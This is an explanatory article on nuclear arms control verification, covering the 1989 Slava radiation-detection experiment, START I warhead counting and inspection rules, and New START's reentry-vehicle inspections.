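Nuclear cruise missiles were hard to verify at sea because a ship could carry long-range cruise missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the two versions often looked identical. On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested whether radiation detectors could find a nuclear warhead on the Soviet cruiser Slava, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organised the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The American scientists took part as private citizens, and the Soviet Navy supplied the ship.

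According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990), the 1989 experiment was the first time the U.S. or Soviet government had knowingly let outsiders bring a high-resolution gamma-ray detector close to one of its warheads. The Soviets told the visitors that the ship carried one nuclear-armed SS-N-12 cruise missile, in a forward launch tube on the starboard side, and no other nuclear weapons.

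The teams brought seven kinds of detector. The main American instrument had a crystal of very pure germanium, about 6 centimetres long and 6 across, cooled with liquid nitrogen. It could measure the energy of each gamma ray precisely enough to identify the isotope that had emitted it. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, reported these total counts:

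| Position of the detector | Distance from warhead | Counting time | Gamma rays per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the loaded launch tube | 0.73 m | 24 minutes | 393.2 |
| On the empty tube beside it | 2.94 m | 10 minutes | 36.3 |
| On the deck | 27 m | 60 minutes | 11.2 |
| On the deck, further away | 32 m | 10 minutes | 11.1 |

At 27 metres, nearly all the gamma rays came from the background. The scientists estimated that the background on the launch tubes was higher, at about 22 a second, probably because of impurities in the steel. Ten minutes of counting might have revealed the warhead at 13 to 20 metres if the background had been even, but it varied by a factor of about two around the ship, so the realistic range was only 2 to 5 metres. A larger detector or a longer count would not have helped, because neither could show whether the extra gamma rays came from a warhead or from the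 ship.

Measuring the energies of the gamma rays solved part of this problem. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at 186 thousand electronvolts (keV) and plutonium-239 at 414 keV, along with several other energies. Ordinary materials contain only minute amounts of either isotope, so a clear signal at these energies is strong evidence of a warhead. The detector found both isotopes, and Fetter and his co-authors estimated that it could have identified either one in ten minutes from 4 metres above the warhead. From the side, they estimated a range of 1.5 metres for the uranium and 3 metres for the plutonium.

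The Slava was a favourable place to try this because its launch tubes stood exposed above the deck and the warhead had no special shielding. A Soviet group tried to find the warhead from a landing ship passing alongside, but failed. The group's gamma-ray detector was much larger but measured energy less precisely.

### Neutrons from a helicopter

Another Soviet group had more success from the air with Sovietnik, a system that the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy had developed. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) describes it in detail. A helicopter carried neutron detectors with an area of about 2.5 square metres and flew slowly past the ship. A laser measured the distance, and a video camera recorded which part of the ship the helicopter was passing. The operators divided the ship into ten zones and looked for any zone where the neutron count exceeded the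 expected background by at least three standard deviations.

Two helicopters made the test, one at about 30 metres and the other at nearly 80. In the zone with the nuclear missile, the closer one registered 6.9 neutrons a second above the background, well above its detection threshold of 2.5. The farther one registered 2.9, just above its threshold of 2.7. Each measurement took about ten seconds.

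The detection at 30 metres is convincing, but the one at nearly 80 metres is much weaker because the count exceeded the threshold by only 7%. On the closer flight, the count in another zone was also slightly above its threshold, and the scientists marked that zone "maybe". They also knew in advance which launcher held the warhead, so the experiment did not test how well Sovietnik could be used to find a warhead on an unfamiliar ship.

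Belyaev and colleagues report that the system had already done so in 1978 and 1979, when it detected nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean, including the aircraft carrier America and the destroyer Barry. Outsiders could not check these results because the US Navy's policy was to neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. The Soviet scientists called Sovietnik only one part of a monitoring system. They had not considered how a navy might conceal its weapons, and they thought that identifying a warhead's type would require a closer inspection.

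### What the gamma-ray spectrum revealed

The germanium detector gave much stronger evidence than a neutron count, but it also collected more information about the warhead. The US Energy Department worried that similar measurements of American weapons would reveal their design. The Slava results provided a real spectrum for examining that concern.

The spectrum contained gamma rays from decay products of uranium-232, an isotope that forms in reactors and does not occur naturally, so the Soviet Union must have recycled reactor uranium for weapons. The signal from uranium-238 was weak, so the uranium in the warhead was highly enriched. The detector also picked up low-energy gamma rays from uranium-235, which could not have passed through much heavy metal, so there was very little heavy metal between the uranium and the detector. The plutonium was about 96% plutonium-239.

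Fetter and colleagues then tried to work out the warhead's structure by modelling it and adjusting the size and thickness of each layer until the calculated gamma rays matched the measurements. They could not get a good match if the uranium directly surrounded the plutonium. If they put a light material such as high explosive around the plutonium instead, many designs fitted. The plutonium could weigh 3 to 6 kilograms and have a radius of 5.4 to 8 centimetres, and the explosive could be 3 to 10 centimetres thick. A change in one value could compensate for a change in another, so the spectrum could not identify the actual design.

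The scientists concluded that such measurements would not reveal sensitive design information if inspectors used only a few positions and counted for less than an hour. The wide ranges support their conclusion about exact dimensions. But ruling out one arrangement of the core still reveals something about the design, and a weapons laboratory with its own secret data might have narrowed the possibilities further. A government might also consider the composition of its plutonium or the history of its uranium sensitive. A state could learn at least as much as this small group of outside physicists inferred from 24 minutes of data.

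To reduce the risk, Fetter and colleagues suggested having the detector record only narrow bands around a few useful energies, such as 186 and 414 keV. Anyone trying to reconstruct the warhead would then have much less data.

### Why sea-launched missiles ended up under declarations

The Soviet government wanted START to limit nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. It argued that reducing other strategic weapons could become meaningless if these new ones multiplied without restriction. It also maintained that the limits could be verified, and the Slava experiment was an attempt to demonstrate this.

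The United States was ahead in deploying these missiles and saw no urgent need for a limit. Its officials argued that verification would be impossible because cruise missiles were so small and could be produced and stored so inconspicuously. The Navy opposed any arrangement that let Soviet inspectors onto its ships or disclosed which ships had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were a sensitive political issue in many of the foreign ports the ships visited, so confirming a warhead aboard could cause trouble with an ally as well as give information to an adversary.

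American critics also argued that the Slava test proved little, because a navy could shield its warheads, hide them below deck or keep them on shore. The scientists answered the first two objections. To hide the Slava's warhead from the germanium detector outside the tube, the crew would have had to weaken the most penetrating gamma rays about a hundredfold. A layer of tungsten that could do this would have fit, but inspectors could have found it by looking inside the tube or by testing whether gamma rays passed through the tube.

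Moving a whole missile below deck also looked difficult, since the Slava's crew apparently could not remove one from its launch tube at sea without a crane from another ship. They could in theory have removed just the warhead and hidden it in a shielded box during an inspection. Fetter and his co-authors thought that reinstalling a warhead at sea would seriously compromise the reliability of an American missile.

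Other American researchers thought inspectors could check nearly all cruise missiles by standing on deck near the launchers. One of them, Townsend, had toured several classes of US ships and said, "It's as if our ships were designed to make verification easy." Under their plan, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Difficulty of Warhead Detection Is Disputed*, inspectors would first examine each missile at a special facility on land. They would use high-energy rays to tell whether it was nuclear or conventional, then mark it with a unique "fingerprint" that they could look for on the ship.

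This plan would have helped inspectors check that a declaration was correct, but not that it was complete. The American objection was strongest on completeness, because a detector on the Slava could not show how many more warheads were in a warehouse on land. Fetter and colleagues thought passive detection might help with some agreements, such as a ban on nuclear weapons aboard certain ships, and be useless for others.

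The experiment did not change the American position. In September 1989, two months after the measurements, officials from both governments met in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and agreed to set the issue aside so that the rest of the START negotiations could continue. Better detectors would probably not have changed this, because the Navy would still have objected to inspections and the United States would still have had no reason to give up its lead.

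START I therefore placed no limit on long-range nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. Alongside the treaty, each government made a politically binding declaration about them. It would announce every year how many it planned to deploy over the next five years, and the number would not exceed 880. The declarations gave neither side a right to inspect the other's ships or storage sites, so each could check the figures only through its own intelligence gathering.

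## START I: assigning each missile type a number of warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991. It took effect in December 1994 and expired on 5 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. SALT II had only sorted missiles into those with MIRVs and those without. START I limited the total number of warheads, so the two governments had to agree how many warheads to count for each missile and bomber. They did this mainly by attribution, which assigned the same number to every missile of a given type, regardless of how many warheads it actually carried.

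The treaty text, in the U.S. State Department's copy, sets lower limits within the overall ceiling of 6,000 warheads. At most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, and at most 1,100 of those on mobile land-based missiles. Heavy missiles, which in practice meant the Soviet SS-18, could account for at most 1,540, or 154 missiles with ten warheads each. The parties had seven years to reach these levels. Counted under the agreed rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271.

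These figures did not describe real stockpiles, because a warhead in START I "is not a physical object, but a unit of account", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, which reproduces the State Department's commentary. The physical object was the reentry vehicle, and a missile could count as more warheads than it had reentry vehicles.

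### The number for each existing missile

For missile types that already existed, Article III simply refers to a list of agreed numbers. The two governments had settled nearly all of them at a summit in December 1987. Some matched the largest number of reentry vehicles recorded in SALT II, while others were much lower:

| Missile | Largest number tested, as recorded in SALT II | Number attributed in START I |
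|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon | 14 | 10 |
| SS-18 | 10 | 10 |
| SS-19 | 6 | 6 |
| SS-N-18 | 7 | 3 |

The negotiated numbers avoided the inflated totals that Lowenthal had calculated in 1982 but allowed some odd exceptions. For example, some Soviet SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles, but each missile counted as one warhead because the vehicles could not be aimed separately.

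Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to its type, or raise that number later. A side could load fewer, but this did not reduce its counted total unless it followed the treaty's separate rules for downloading.

The parties counted every deployed silo, mobile launcher and submarine tube as holding a missile, whether or not it did, so neither could claim that a silo was empty when a satellite passed over. A missile removed for maintenance still counted as being in its launcher, so it was not counted twice.

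The United States planned to remove the missiles from two old Poseidon submarines and use the submarines to carry combat swimmers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, each submarine would still count as 16 launchers and 160 warheads until the United States had eliminated that submarine's launch tubes under the treaty's procedures.

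### New missiles and the 40 percent floor

The negotiators could not list numbers for future missiles, so each new type would count as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested it. As in SALT II, any manoeuvre for releasing a reentry vehicle counted as part of a test, even if the missile released nothing.

This rule alone would have left an obvious way to cheat. A state could build a missile able to carry six warheads, test it with two and have it count as two. START I therefore set a minimum based on throw-weight:

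N = 0.4 × T / w, rounded down

A missile's minimum warhead count is calculated by dividing 40 percent of its throw-weight by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle its owner has tested on it. The State Department's example is a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440, and dividing by 100 gives 4.4, so the missile counts as at least four warheads. It would count as four even if its owner had tested it with only two, and as six if its owner had tested it with six.

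Reentry vehicles take up roughly half of a modern missile's throw-weight, and fuel, guidance equipment and the dispensing mechanism take up most of the rest. A 50% figure would therefore have been more realistic, and would have given five warheads in the example. The Soviet Union insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient and it did not want them counted as carrying more warheads than they could. The 40% floor could therefore slightly undercount the warheads on an efficient missile, but it ruled out the largest understatements.

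A state might also have tried to get a low warhead number for a new missile type by testing it with heavy reentry vehicles first and switching to lighter ones later. START I banned any later test of the type with lighter reentry vehicles or a greater throw-weight if the change would have raised that number.

The floor did not automatically apply to a missile with several reentry vehicles and a "fundamentally new" front section. The parties first had to discuss the missile in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled questions about the treaty. Until they agreed, the missile would count as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it had been tested with. Each side could have at most two such new types, and the other side had to be able to verify the new design by national technical means.

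The United States sold Trident II missiles to Britain, which was not a party to START I and could test them with any number of warheads. American negotiators told the Soviets that British tests would not change the number attributed to the American missile, and that they would treat any missile launched from American soil as American and subject to all the treaty's limits. The Soviet negotiator accepted these assurances. A British test from a submarine could still have shown that the missile could carry more than eight reentry vehicles, without changing the American count.

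### Downloading and the old platform

Downloading let a state reduce the number of warheads attributed to a missile it already had. The state did not have to destroy the missile, but the missile might later carry its old load again. START I therefore capped each side's total reduction from downloading at 1,250 warheads at any one time, about a fifth of the overall warhead ceiling.

The United States could download the Minuteman III and two other types. Reducing 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used up 1,000 of the 1,250 warheads it could remove by downloading. For types other than the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18, each side could remove no more than 500 warheads in total and no more than four from each missile. The Soviet Union could not download the SS-18, and neither side could download new types.

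A reentry vehicle platform with empty places would make reloading easier, so the United States had to destroy the old platform on every downloaded Minuteman III and fit a new one. For other types, a country had to replace the platform only if it removed more than two warheads per missile. Such a missile could therefore go from eight warheads to six and keep a platform with two empty places.

This safeguard was limited because the treaty did not define "reentry vehicle platform", so each side decided for itself what to destroy. The other side had no right to confirm the destruction.

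Other terms made a downloaded force easier to check and harder to exploit. Land-based missiles of the same type could not share a base if they had different attributed numbers, and submarine missiles of the same type could not be based on the same ocean if their numbers differed. An inspector visiting a base would therefore have only one number to check for each type. Once a state had downloaded a land-based type to six warheads, it could not deploy a new land-based type with more than six. Otherwise it could have used the places it freed to build a new missile with more warheads. Downloading the Minuteman III or SS-N-18 did not trigger this limit.

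The SS-N-18 was a special case because the Soviet Union said it had already reduced the number of warheads on the missile. The 1987 summit had listed it at seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet officials said that every SS-N-18 now carried three and that they had destroyed all the platforms that held seven. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter to James Baker that December and added that the new front sections could not hold more than three.

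The negotiators agreed to attribute three warheads to the SS-N-18, although American intelligence could not confirm the Soviet statement. In return, they counted the four warheads removed from each missile against the Soviet downloading allowance of 1,250. A force of 200 missiles would have used up 800 of that allowance, leaving the Soviet Union less room to download other missiles.

START II, a 1993 agreement that never took effect, revived the argument over platforms. It would have let Russia reduce 105 SS-19s from six warheads to one without replacing their platforms. START I would have limited the reduction to four warheads per missile and required new platforms. Reason's *Defense* (1993), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, warned that Russia could put back 525 warheads "almost overnight". The United States, which planned to replace the Minuteman III's platform, would have needed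 several years to do the same.

The figure of 525 is right, since each of the 105 missiles would have had five empty places. "Almost overnight" is probably too fast, because crews would have had to bring the warheads to the silos and open every missile. But the comparison with the Minuteman III shows why negotiators cared about the platform. Replacing the platform could turn a reload into a long engineering project that the other side was more likely to notice.

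### Bombers that carried twice what they counted for

For missiles, the attributed number was a cap on the real load. For bombers it could be far below the real load. Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20. Each Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. These discounts applied to the first 150 American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones:

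| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers at the reduced rate | 150 | 180 |
| Warheads counted per bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Most cruise missiles allowed per bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Total counted | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Total allowed | 3,000 | 2,880 |

The two sides could therefore have had 1,500 and 1,440 cruise missiles that did not count. Moscow had objected to the undercount, and the thresholds were a compromise. Each bomber above its side's threshold counted as the number of cruise missiles its type and variant was equipped to carry. Some American B-52Hs were equipped for 12 and others for 20, so any B-52H above the threshold would have counted as 20 unless the United States declared the two kinds as separate variants.

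The discount was larger for bombers equipped only for other nuclear weapons, which counted as one warhead each. The B-2 would count as one as long as the United States never tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile from any B-2.

Since the count depended on a bomber's equipment, the parties needed to know which bombers were equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Those bombers had to look different from others of the same type and use separate air bases. The parties could also inspect bombers and check that no long-range nuclear cruise missiles were stored at the bases for other bombers. These measures helped confirm which counting rate applied to an aircraft, but did not bring that rate closer to the aircraft's actual load.

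### Inspecting the front of a missile

Inspectors still needed to look inside missiles, because a state might load more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to that missile type. Each side could inspect the front sections of ten deployed missiles a year. Annex 3 of the inspection protocol, the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, describes the steps.

For a missile in a silo, the inspectors chose the launcher and used a satellite receiver to check that their escorts had taken them to the right one. They then stood within 50 metres, with a clear view of the silo's upper edge. From the moment the door opened, they watched to make sure nobody removed a reentry vehicle. They could also check any vehicle or container that entered or left the area.

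The host country prepared the front section out of the inspectors' sight, in the silo, in a vehicle or at a special site nearby. It took off all or part of the shroud, the outer casing that protects the front section during launch, and could put covers over the reentry vehicles and their platform. Inspectors could look at the covers before the host fitted them and measure any that were rigid. They then had 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away. Afterwards they could search the vehicle or site for any reentry vehicles the host might have removed and hidden.

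Inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to its type. A Trident II, which counted as eight, would pass whether it carried eight or three. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their shapes and exact number, as long as inspectors could still rule out a ninth.

If the inspectors saw too many objects, the host had to prove that the extra ones were not reentry vehicles. The State Department's commentary on the annex, published by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the absence of radiation would not be enough to prove this. START I defined a reentry vehicle by what it was built to do, so one without a nuclear device inside still counted.

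Radiation measurements could still help. In a 2003 statement published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Russia set out procedures for using radiation detectors on objects in the SS-18's front section that it had declared not to be reentry vehicles. The treaty's equipment list, the U.S. State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*, includes a neutron detector with counting times of 150 or 1,000 seconds and a small neutron source to calibrate it.

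The treaty also had to stop each side from keeping missiles out of the inspectors' reach. Submarines in dry dock were exempt from these inspections, so the treaty allowed only two at a time within five kilometres of each submarine base. It banned underground shelters that missile submarines could enter. The Soviet Union had once started building three such tunnels near its bases, and it agreed to keep them inaccessible to vessels of any size.

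### The disputes over covers

A cover had to hide the design of the front section while leaving enough visible for an inspector to rule out extra reentry vehicles. The parties argued for years over whether some covers did both. Two disputes, one over an American missile and one over a Russian one, ended with nearly the same solution.

The United States used a hard cover on the Trident II. The missile could carry more than the eight warheads attributed to it, and inspectors worried that they could not confirm the limit with the cover in place. In February 2005, the United States demonstrated a measuring device at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) explains how inspectors would use it in later inspections.

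After the 15 minutes of viewing, two pairs of inspectors took turns at the launch tube, watching American personnel measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. At the demonstration, this distance had been 23 centimetres for one configuration of the missile and 24 for the other. If both new measurements were within three centimetres of the demonstration figure, the inspectors accepted that the cover was in the same position as before. The height presumably mattered because a cover in a different position might have left room for something extra.

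The inspectors entered an asterisk in their report rather than "eight", with a note saying that the measurement had "indirectly confirmed" a load of no more than eight. This wording was accurate because they had confirmed only the position of the cover, and relied on the demonstration to link that position to the number of reentry vehicles.

Russia's SS-25 counted as one warhead, and its cover had rigid parts at the front and rear, with rings and spokes. Russia held its demonstration at the Vypolzovo missile base in February 2006. The parties recorded four dimensions, which appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007):

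| Part of the cover | Measurement at the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Outer ring at the front, outside diameter | 134 cm |
| Outer ring at the rear, outside diameter | 132 cm |
| Inner ring at the rear, smallest inside diameter | 87 cm |
| Whole cover, length | 229 cm |

At each inspection, inspectors would measure all four dimensions twice, and each average had to be within 5% of the recorded figure. For the inner ring, 5% was a little over four centimetres. The ring had to fit around the front section, so its size probably limited how much could be inside.

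The inspectors also needed to know that the crew had not swapped or dismantled the rear part once it was out of sight. Before the crew fitted it, escorts threaded a wire cable through all its components, and the inspectors put a seal on the cable's ends. The escorts then tied a cord around one of the spokes and left its ends long enough to hang outside the cover. The inspectors put two seals on the knot and could see them throughout the 15-minute viewing. Afterwards they checked the cable, the cord and all three seals, and if everything was in order, they recorded another "indirectly confirmed" result.

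Both procedures depended on the original demonstration. If it had shown convincingly that a cover in that position could not hide an extra reentry vehicle, a few measurements were enough to extend the result to other missiles. Repeating the measurements could not make up for an unconvincing demonstration. The procedures revealed almost nothing about the warheads, which explains their appeal to both governments. They also came late. The United States gave its Trident II statement nearly 11 years after START I took effect, and its SS-25 statement only two and a half years before the treaty expired.

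Neither dispute showed that a missile was overloaded. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* describes the US State Department's 2010 compliance report, which covered the treaty until it expired and discussed issues the department had tracked publicly for many years.

### Why the count depended on flight data

Inspections could show that a missile carried no more than its attributed number of warheads, but the parties first had to work out that number for each new type. They needed to know how many reentry vehicles its owner had tested on it, how heavy these were and how much the missile could lift. Each side learned much of this from the other's telemetry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) gives this as the reason START I relied so heavily on exchanging telemetry.

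Acceleration data are especially useful because an engine with constant thrust accelerates a lighter object faster, so a change in acceleration reveals a change in mass. If the dispensing mechanism and its load weigh 1,000 kilograms and the mechanism releases a 100-kilogram reentry vehicle, the remaining 900 kilograms will accelerate about 11% faster at the same thrust. By tracking these changes through a flight, analysts can estimate how many objects the missile released and how much each weighed. They can also use the data to estimate throw-weight, which START I limited to a combined 3,600 tonnes for each side's deployed missiles.

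START I avoided the arguments over encryption that arose under SALT II by setting a general rule that a state had to take measurements on board during every flight test and broadcast all of them. The rule also barred the state from encrypting or jamming the signal, beaming it too narrowly for others to receive, or storing data in a capsule for recovery after the flight.

The parties also gave each other tapes of the broadcasts, in case the other side's receivers had missed something. They included a profile of the missile's acceleration and a guide to the format of the data. The guide identified the channels that showed acceleration and the commands for separating stages and reentry vehicles, along with their times. The testing state did not have to explain what all the other channels meant. If one side supplied tapes for more flights in a year than the other, it could claim back the difference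 in cost.

Each side could keep some warhead data private by encrypting or storing data from the front section in up to eleven flight tests a year. It could encrypt data only in tests of retired missiles and in two tests a year of one existing type, and only after the front section had separated from the rest of the missile. It could not send data about the booster or dispensing mechanism through a reentry vehicle's encrypted channel. The exception therefore let a state hide how a reentry vehicle behaved without hiding the data needed for counting.

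### A count of 5,900 for fewer than 2,200 deployed warheads

Under START I's counting rules, the United States had more than 5,900 warheads in July 2009, when the parties last exchanged data. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Pentagon put the number deployed below 2,200, the limit in the Moscow Treaty. The Arms Control Association gives similar figures. By these figures, the treaty count exceeded the number deployed by at least 3,700, although the United States had broken no rule.

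Most of the difference came from missiles. *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, an official breakdown from that January, lists 5,576 American warheads and attributes 4,514 of them to missiles, which leaves 1,062 for bombers. If the United States already had only 2,200 deployed warheads in January, all of them on missiles, the missile count would have been too high by 2,314, more than two thirds of the whole difference. In practice some deployed weapons belonged to bombers, so the missiles' share was even larger.

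Much of this came from missiles that carried fewer warheads than their attributed number. An American submarine with 24 Trident II missiles counted as 192 warheads. If each missile carried four, the real total was 96. The United States could load its missiles this lightly at any time, but to lower the official count it would have had to follow the downloading rules, which set quotas and required uniform loads for each ocean.

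The START I count included warheads for launchers that held no missiles. A submarine in overhaul still counted as fully armed, as did an empty silo or a retired submarine whose tubes the United States had not yet eliminated. The Pentagon's figure left these out because it included only warheads the Pentagon considered operationally deployed. The published totals do not show how much of the gap between the two figures came from empty launchers and how much from missiles carrying fewer warheads than the treaty assigned them.

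Russia's count had the same problem on a smaller scale. The official figure for January 2009 was 3,909 warheads. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009), an independent project that follows the Russian arsenal, used the July exchange to estimate that Russian forces could carry 2,683. Even that estimate included at least two submarines in overhaul and others that Russia was dismantling.

When negotiators designed START I, the main concern about its count was that it would leave out thousands of bomber weapons. By 2009 both countries had reduced their forces, and the larger error was overcounting. The count still gave a reliable upper limit on missile warheads, but Russia could not use it or the inspections behind it to confirm that the United States had gone below 2,200 warheads, because a lightly loaded missile passed the same inspection as a full one.

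New START replaced the number assigned to each missile type with a count of the warheads actually on the missiles. In September 2011 the American warhead total under the new rules was 1,790, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011).

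## New START: declaring and inspecting the load of each missile

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010, four months after START I expired. It took effect in February 2011 and gave each side seven years to meet its limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two governments agreed in early 2021 to extend it for five years, until February 2026.

START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile. A Trident II with four reentry vehicles therefore counted as four warheads instead of eight.

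Each side could have up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third limit allowed up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The negotiators added it to restrain breakout, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the American government's commentary for the Senate. Without it, a state could have kept hundreds of empty silos and filled them quickly.

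The new rule also stopped counting most of the phantom warheads that START I had attributed to empty launchers. When a crew took a missile out of its silo, even for maintenance, both became non-deployed. The owner had to report the change within five days. The missile's warheads dropped out of the total, but the silo still counted toward the limit of 800.

"Warhead" was still a counting unit, so a reentry vehicle with a conventional explosive counted the same as a nuclear one. But if a missile carried at least one nuclear reentry vehicle, non-nuclear objects beside it, such as decoys and ballast, did not count. The parties assumed nobody would have a military reason to mix nuclear and conventional reentry vehicles on one missile.

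New START's count was more accurate than START I's, but it put a looser limit on how many warheads a state could add later, because empty places on a missile no longer counted. Hans Kristensen, who tracked nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in March 2010 that American missiles had many empty places, while Russia's were thought to be loaded almost to capacity. By his account, the United States had resisted limits on its ability to reload, and the treaty's high ceiling on delivery vehicles protected that ability.

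### One warhead for each bomber

New START still attributed a fixed number of warheads to each bomber. It counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whereas START I had counted most bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as eight or ten. Kristensen put the actual capacity of American and Russian bombers at between six and 20 weapons each.

According to the American commentary, neither country kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day, so under the missile rule every bomber would have counted as zero warheads. The negotiators wanted the count to reflect that crews could load weapons stored on or near the base, but they chose a low number because bombers are slow and poorly suited to a surprise first strike.

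Kristensen reported another reason, given by unnamed American officials. They said the United States had wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons, but Russia refused to allow inspections of the storage bunkers at bomber bases. This is only one side's account, but it fits the official one, since the weapons were in bunkers and any real count would have had to start there.

Neither explanation shows why the number should be one. Kristensen asked why the parties had not chosen 10, as in START I, or 12, which he described as a medium load. When a reporter asked Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control, to explain the rule, she talked instead about why the treaty was important.

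He estimated how the rule would have applied to the forces of 2010:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic warheads, estimated | 2,100 | 2,600 |
| Number under New START's rules | 1,650 | 1,740 |
| Warheads left out | 450 | 860 |

The rule therefore left out about a fifth of the American total and a third of the Russian one. It also left more of the 1,550-warhead limit for missiles. A side with 60 bombers used only 60 of its 1,550, leaving 1,490 for missiles. If each bomber had counted as ten warheads, it would have had 950 left.

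Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States had chosen to count the weapons stored at bomber bases. This gave it a reason to move them elsewhere, and it moved many to central depots. New START removed that incentive by counting each bomber as one warhead. A base with 22 B-52s counted as 22 warheads whether its bunkers were empty or held hundreds of weapons.

Inspectors could still look into a bomber's weapons bay and count any nuclear weapons, which the host could put under soft covers. They would normally have expected to find none. A count of zero could confirm the host's declaration about that aircraft, but the bomber still counted as one warhead in the total.

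### A Type One inspection

Each year, each side could make up to ten Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles and bombers, and up to eight Type Two inspections, mainly at sites that held non-deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors counted reentry vehicles during Type One inspections. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out most of the procedure.

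The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but did not say which base it would inspect. The team flew to an agreed point of entry and then had up to four hours to name the base. The host had to freeze activity there within an hour of the naming deadline.

During the freeze, crews could not remove from the site any missiles, mobile launchers or closed vehicles large enough to hold a missile. They could not open a silo door or begin installing or removing reentry vehicles. Submarines had to stay within the marked waters around their base and out of dry dock. The only exception was work to deal with an emergency involving a submarine, launcher, missile or bomber.

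The inspectors might need up to a day to reach the base, so for some hours they could not see whether the host was complying with the freeze. Satellites might have detected an open silo door. The main protection was probably that changing a missile's load takes time and heavy equipment, and the crew did not yet know which missile the inspectors would choose.

At the base, the escorts declared how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile there was carrying, and the inspectors then chose one missile to inspect. The host therefore had to commit to a number for every missile before it learned which one they would check. If it had overloaded several, it could not steer the inspectors away from them or correct the loads in time.

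The inspectors next had to confirm that they were at the right missile. At a silo, an escort used a satellite receiver to take a position reading, which had to match the declared coordinates to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (12 seconds of latitude is about 370 metres). Because the host supplied the receivers, the inspectors first tested them at two reference points, one chosen by each side, and then sealed them in a case for the journey.

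Each missile also had a unique identifier, a permanent number that its owner applied to the first stage and repeated on its canister and on or near its launcher. The two sides recorded these numbers in a shared database. Inspectors could read the number on the chosen missile and on every non-deployed missile at the site. Finding a missile whose number was missing from the database, or that was declared to be somewhere else, would have been evidence of a false declaration.

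Each owner marked its missiles with identifiers using its own technology, so it could have painted the same number on two missiles. But it would then have had to keep inspectors from seeing both copies at once, or at least ensure that any copy they read was at the declared location. The identifiers therefore made it riskier to mix undeclared missiles with declared ones, but did not help inspectors find a missile that stayed at a secret site.

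Much of the remaining procedure resembled START I's. The inspectors watched the launcher open and checked anything that entered or left the area, while the host prepared the front section out of their sight, in the launcher or nearby. If a crew separated the front section from the missile inside the launcher, a few inspectors could look at the top of the missile for up to three minutes each to check that nothing remained there. Mobile missiles and submarines could move to a special site for the viewing, but the inspectors had to keep them in sight throughout, and a submarine had to travel on the surface.

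If the host used a room, the inspectors first searched it for other reentry vehicles. They then watched or sealed the exits while the crew removed the shroud and fitted covers.

These covers had caused years of argument under START I, when they only had to let an inspector rule out extra reentry vehicles. Under New START, they had to let the inspector confirm that the missile carried exactly the declared number. The host could cover each reentry vehicle separately or use one rigid base with a separate cone over each. Inspectors could measure hard covers before the crew fitted them. A country had to demonstrate a hard cover, or one with a rigid frame under soft material, the first time it used one.

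The time limit and distance for the viewing were the same as in START I. If the host had declared four reentry vehicles, the inspectors had to see four covered shapes. Either three or five would have been a discrepancy, so when inspectors searched afterwards for any reentry vehicle the crew had removed, they also checked under the shroud.

If something remained unclear, the escorts photographed it with their own camera after the inspectors had agreed on the angle. Both sides signed the prints and attached them to the inspection report. The report also recorded practical problems, such as a broken seal on a receiver, which did not stop the inspection. It contained no ruling on whether either side had violated the treaty, but the two governments could take that question to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's counterpart to the earlier commissions.

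The inspectors could also choose a launcher that the host had declared empty. If it contained a missile, they had the right to count that missile's reentry vehicles too. This made it harder to keep a loaded missile out of the count by declaring its launcher empty.

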